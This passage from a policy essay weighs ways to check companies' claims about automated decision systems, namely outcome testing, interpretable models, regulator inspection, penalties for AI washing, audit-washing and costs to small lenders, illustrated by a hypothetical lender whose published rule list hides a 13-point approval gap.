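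The model's biggest limitation is its assumption that companies cannot lie. A developer facing a heavy penalty for leaving out its approval gap might invent a figure. Assurance should handle this well, because a verifier can recount the approvals. The model also takes the results as given, so it cannot predict whether a developer would respond to the law by making its system fairer. And it assumes that everyone can recognise a good result when a company publishes one, which is harder with explanations because no explanation is uniquely correct.

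### Testing outcomes instead of explanations

Some people would rather measure how a system treats different groups and ignore what its developer says about it. They argue that people suffer from unfair decisions rather than poor descriptions of them, so a regulator with a limited budget should look for the harm directly. In *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known success of this approach, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested facial analysis systems on a diverse set of faces without help from the developers. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), their work exposed hidden bias and led to fairer systems.

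Outcome tests can also refute a developer's claims. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that test results from NIST, the US standards institute, undermined that claim. Nobody needed to know how the software worked to find this out.

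An outcome test would reveal the lender's 13-point gap without anyone having to examine the rule list. If a law could require only one check, this would probably be the one to choose. But a lender could pass an outcome test while giving applicants false reasons for their refusals, and an applicant given a false reason may spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

Outcome testing also involves disputed choices. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the obstacles auditors face include restricted access to data and uncertainty about which measure of fairness fits the case. A developer allowed to choose the measure can choose a flattering one, as it can with explanations.

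### Requiring systems that people can read

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, the critic of after-the-fact explanations, suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a system too complex to understand if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require developers of complex systems to report how accurate interpretable ones are at the same task. She argues that interpretable systems are often about as good on structured data, such as credit records.

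This proposal suits the lender better than it suits most companies, because the lender could adopt its own published rule list as the real system. That would change 90 decisions in 1,000, cut the actual approval gap to 5.8 points, and raise the explanation's fidelity to 100%. The lender would presumably object that the list predicts repayment less well, and under Rudin's milder rule it would have to publish the figures to support that.

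Readable rules can still be unfair. An applicant who sees "postcode" in a rule cannot tell how closely postcodes match race in the lender's area. A verifier would have much less work, but would still need to confirm that the lender uses the published rules and that no fraud filter rejects people first. The proposal offers little help with language models, because a short list of rules cannot replace them.

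### Inspection by regulators

Regulators can compel companies to hand over documents, and they do not depend on the companies to rehire them. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office has a framework for auditing AI systems. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes such an audit as a thorough evaluation of an organisation's procedures, records and activities.

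In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas asked for both marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A regulator with both can compare what a company tells the public with what its staff tell one another. A private verifier usually needs a contract to see the internal documents.

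Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and speed to oversee the most advanced AI. A lender's system is much easier to understand, but there are many lenders.

An agency's priorities also change with the government. On 1 July 2026, as directed by an executive order, the FTC published a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). It warned companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). A developer that reduced its approval gap to satisfy a state might therefore attract the attention of the FTC, which had earlier pursued IntelliVision over bias. Private verifiers who work to published criteria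 would be less exposed to such reversals, though a legislature could still rewrite the criteria.

### Penalties for false claims

Deceiving customers and investors is already illegal, so another option is to enforce the existing law. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". With enforcement alone, honest companies would pay nothing for verification, and the state would not need a new profession of AI verifiers.

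Regulators have used those laws against "AI washing", a term derived from greenwashing that means exaggerating or inventing what a company's AI does. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued the first four cases in the table, and the FTC brought the last two. *The First Real Test*, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers the four SEC cases.

| Company | Claim | Regulator's allegation | Result |
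|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI predicted which companies would succeed | It lacked the capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient | Its AI detected advertising fraud | The chief executive fabricated the results | Chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
| Nate | Its app bought goods without human help | Call-centre workers placed the orders | Founder charged, pleaded not guilty |
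| IntelliVision | Its software had no gender or racial bias | It had no evidence for this | Order to have proper tests behind future claims |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | Their AI targeted advertisements by listening to conversations | The service could not do this | $930,000 in payments |

The cases have continued under the present US administration. The FTC (2026) made the Cox orders final in August. Cox will pay $880,000 of the total and its partners $25,000 each. PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000* (2026) reports that the money will compensate Cox's customers. In October, the SEC's enforcement chief said the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). State attorneys general are also using consumer protection and advertising laws against AI products,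 according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Private investors filed 7 class actions over AI claims in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

Milder pressure than a legal duty sometimes leads developers to change their claims too. Hodge (2026) reports in *Criminally Overhyped* that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung have revised or withdrawn some claims about AI products after inquiries by the advertising industry's own watchdog.

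Almost all of these cases concern plainly false claims about what a product could do. Prosecutors allege that the actual automation rate of Nate's app was "effectively zero", and no one would need a verifier's judgment to see the problem. The lender's rule list is harder to challenge, because its 91% fidelity figure is accurate and the developer never discloses the system's 5.8-point approval gap.

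The IntelliVision case is the closest to the lender's. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company had no evidence for its claim of zero bias. It also alleged that the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of those images, instead of the millions of faces it advertised.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, added an argument that would help with AI explanations. He thought that because IntelliVision had not defined "bias", it had to support every reasonable interpretation of the word, including equal rates of false matches and missed matches across groups. By the same reasoning, a developer who writes "our system does not consider race" would need evidence about stand-ins for race as well as about the race field. Vague wording would therefore require more evidence than precise wording. But Ferguson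 was giving only his own view, and a company can avoid the problem by making no claim about bias.

The penalties are also small. If a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of paying what Delphia paid, its expected penalty is $22,500, which would deter few companies that hope to raise millions. According to the FTC, IntelliVision's final order forbids misrepresentations and unsupported claims but includes no fine, although each future violation could cost up to $51,744. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but prosecutors have to prove fraud, which a developer who published a misleading explanation in good faith has not committed.

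Enforcement and assurance can support each other. The SEC accused Kubient's former chief executive of lying to the company's auditors as well as to investors. Auditors will not always catch a determined liar, but prosecutors can charge lying to them as an additional offence.

### Audit washing

Critics of compulsory audits fear that bad audits will do more harm than no audits. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call this "audit-washing" and compare it to greenwashing. Their German Marshall Fund paper, *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warns that a company can "claim credit without doing the work", and that a poor audit may even excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. Green marketing had this problem before AI did. When TerraChoice repeated its survey of environmental claims in 2009, it added false suggestions of third-party endorsement to its list of faults.

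An audit can fail because of a flawed standard as well as a flawed auditor. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. It argues that a badly designed standard lends credibility to audits that arguably comply with it but don't achieve its creators' goals. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) criticises the EU's platform audits for inconsistent approaches and methods too weak for complex algorithms. It proposes that auditors simulate users and study how the platform responds.

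*Fairness Audits as Theater*, an ICLR blog post, calls current fairness audits "legitimation theater". It argues that they create a false sense of resolution while marginalising the communities that algorithms affect most, and that those communities should take part in oversight.

Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests how false comfort from an audit could do damage. Suppose campaigners and journalists have a 25% chance of catching a misleading explanation, which puts the ratio at 1. If most of them look elsewhere because they trust an official-looking certificate, and the verifier is too lenient to catch what they would have caught, the chance might fall to 10%. The ratio would then drop to 0.4, and misleading would become worthwhile again for some developers, even though the law had added an audit.

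The usual reply is that outside scrutiny has exposed bias and led to improvements. *Can AI be Auditable?* adds that successes are hard to find because companies often fix problems before the public hears of them. In one of its examples, Twitter published the code that cropped users' photos and held a contest for outsiders to find biases in it. In another, Brazil's space research agency publishes the code and results of its forest monitoring, which journalists and campaigners use to check official claims, including the government's enforcement statistics.

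These examples are good arguments for giving outsiders access, but weaker ones for compulsory assurance, because nobody in them was a verifier working for the company. The same law could provide for both. Raji, Xu and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight*, stress measures that allow third parties to participate effectively. A law on explanations could give qualified researchers access to the same test interface as the official verifier, which would make scrutiny less likely to end once a certificate was issued.

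Box-ticking is harder to avoid, because fixed criteria stop developers from choosing flattering ones but also let them prepare for exactly what will be tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of only validating the company's, and they want to protect the criteria against gaming. A law could set a minimum list of claims and tests and require the verifier to add others without notice. For the lender, the fixed list would include the approval gap, and a surprise test might change postcode and length of residence together.

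### Cost and small developers

Verification costs about the same however many people a system judges, so it burdens small businesses most. If learning how a system works costs $60,000 and testing it costs $40,000, a lender with 1,000 applicants would pay $100 per applicant in the first year, compared with 10 cents for a lender with a million. The $100 could exceed the profit on a small loan.

Sharing the cost of learning a system would help, since many lenders buy from the same developers. If 50 lenders used one system, each would pay $1,200 towards that cost. Each would still need some of its own testing, because lenders set different approval thresholds and have different applicants. A regulator could also require only the cheap checks from small companies, such as a recount of approvals for each group.

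Exempting small developers altogether is risky because a company with ten employees can sell a system used to judge a million people. A threshold based on the number of people affected would reflect the potential harm better than one based on staff or revenue. But any threshold gives companies just above it a reason to split up or count differently.

The law would also have to define its scope without relying on the word "AI". Hodge points out that the term has no universally accepted definition, and that companies that apply it to ordinary software may take on compliance costs for no benefit. A duty that covered all automated credit decisions, whatever the technology, would avoid these problems and stop developers from escaping the duty by renaming their products.

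### Versions of the duty

An audit can be part of an industry code, a condition for immunity from liability, or a regulatory requirement (Goodman and Trehu, *Algorithmic Auditing*, 2023). Brundage and colleagues also propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. The legal duties described below differ in what triggers them, what the verifier examines, and how thoroughly.

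| Trigger | Scope | Level of assurance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes an explanation | That explanation | Limited | Developers may publish less |
| A system makes high-stakes decisions about many people | Approval rates for each group | Reasonable | Explanations can still mislead |
| A system makes high-stakes decisions about many people | Approval rates, the general explanation and a sample of individual reasons | Reasonable for counts and fair presentation, limited for the rest | The most expensive |
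| A public body buys the system | Whatever the contract requires | Set by the contract | Private lenders escape |
| The developer wants protection from lawsuits | The claims that the protection covers | Reasonable | A lenient report could shield a harmful system |
| Complaints, or signs of a false claim | Whatever the regulator chooses | Reasonable | People who don't suspect bias don't complain |

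Much existing law is less demanding than any of these. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* describes the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems as mostly self-regulatory.

The model is stronger evidence against the first version than against the others, because a developer can avoid that duty by saying nothing. Immunity from lawsuits would give developers a strong reason to buy assurance, but it would also reduce the penalty for misleading people, which is one of the two things that deter them. A legislature would need confidence in the verifiers before offering immunity.

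The broad third version would suit the lender best, if the lender could afford it. A cheaper arrangement would combine yearly checks of approval rates with a full examination whenever those checks or a complaint raised concerns. The yearly figures would show the 13-point gap without any applicant having to suspect it, and the verifier could then ask why the published rule list shows less than half of it. The arrangement would work less well on a system that approves both groups at similar rates but gives false reasons in its refusal letters. To catch such a system, the regulator would also have to pick some systems at random for full examination.
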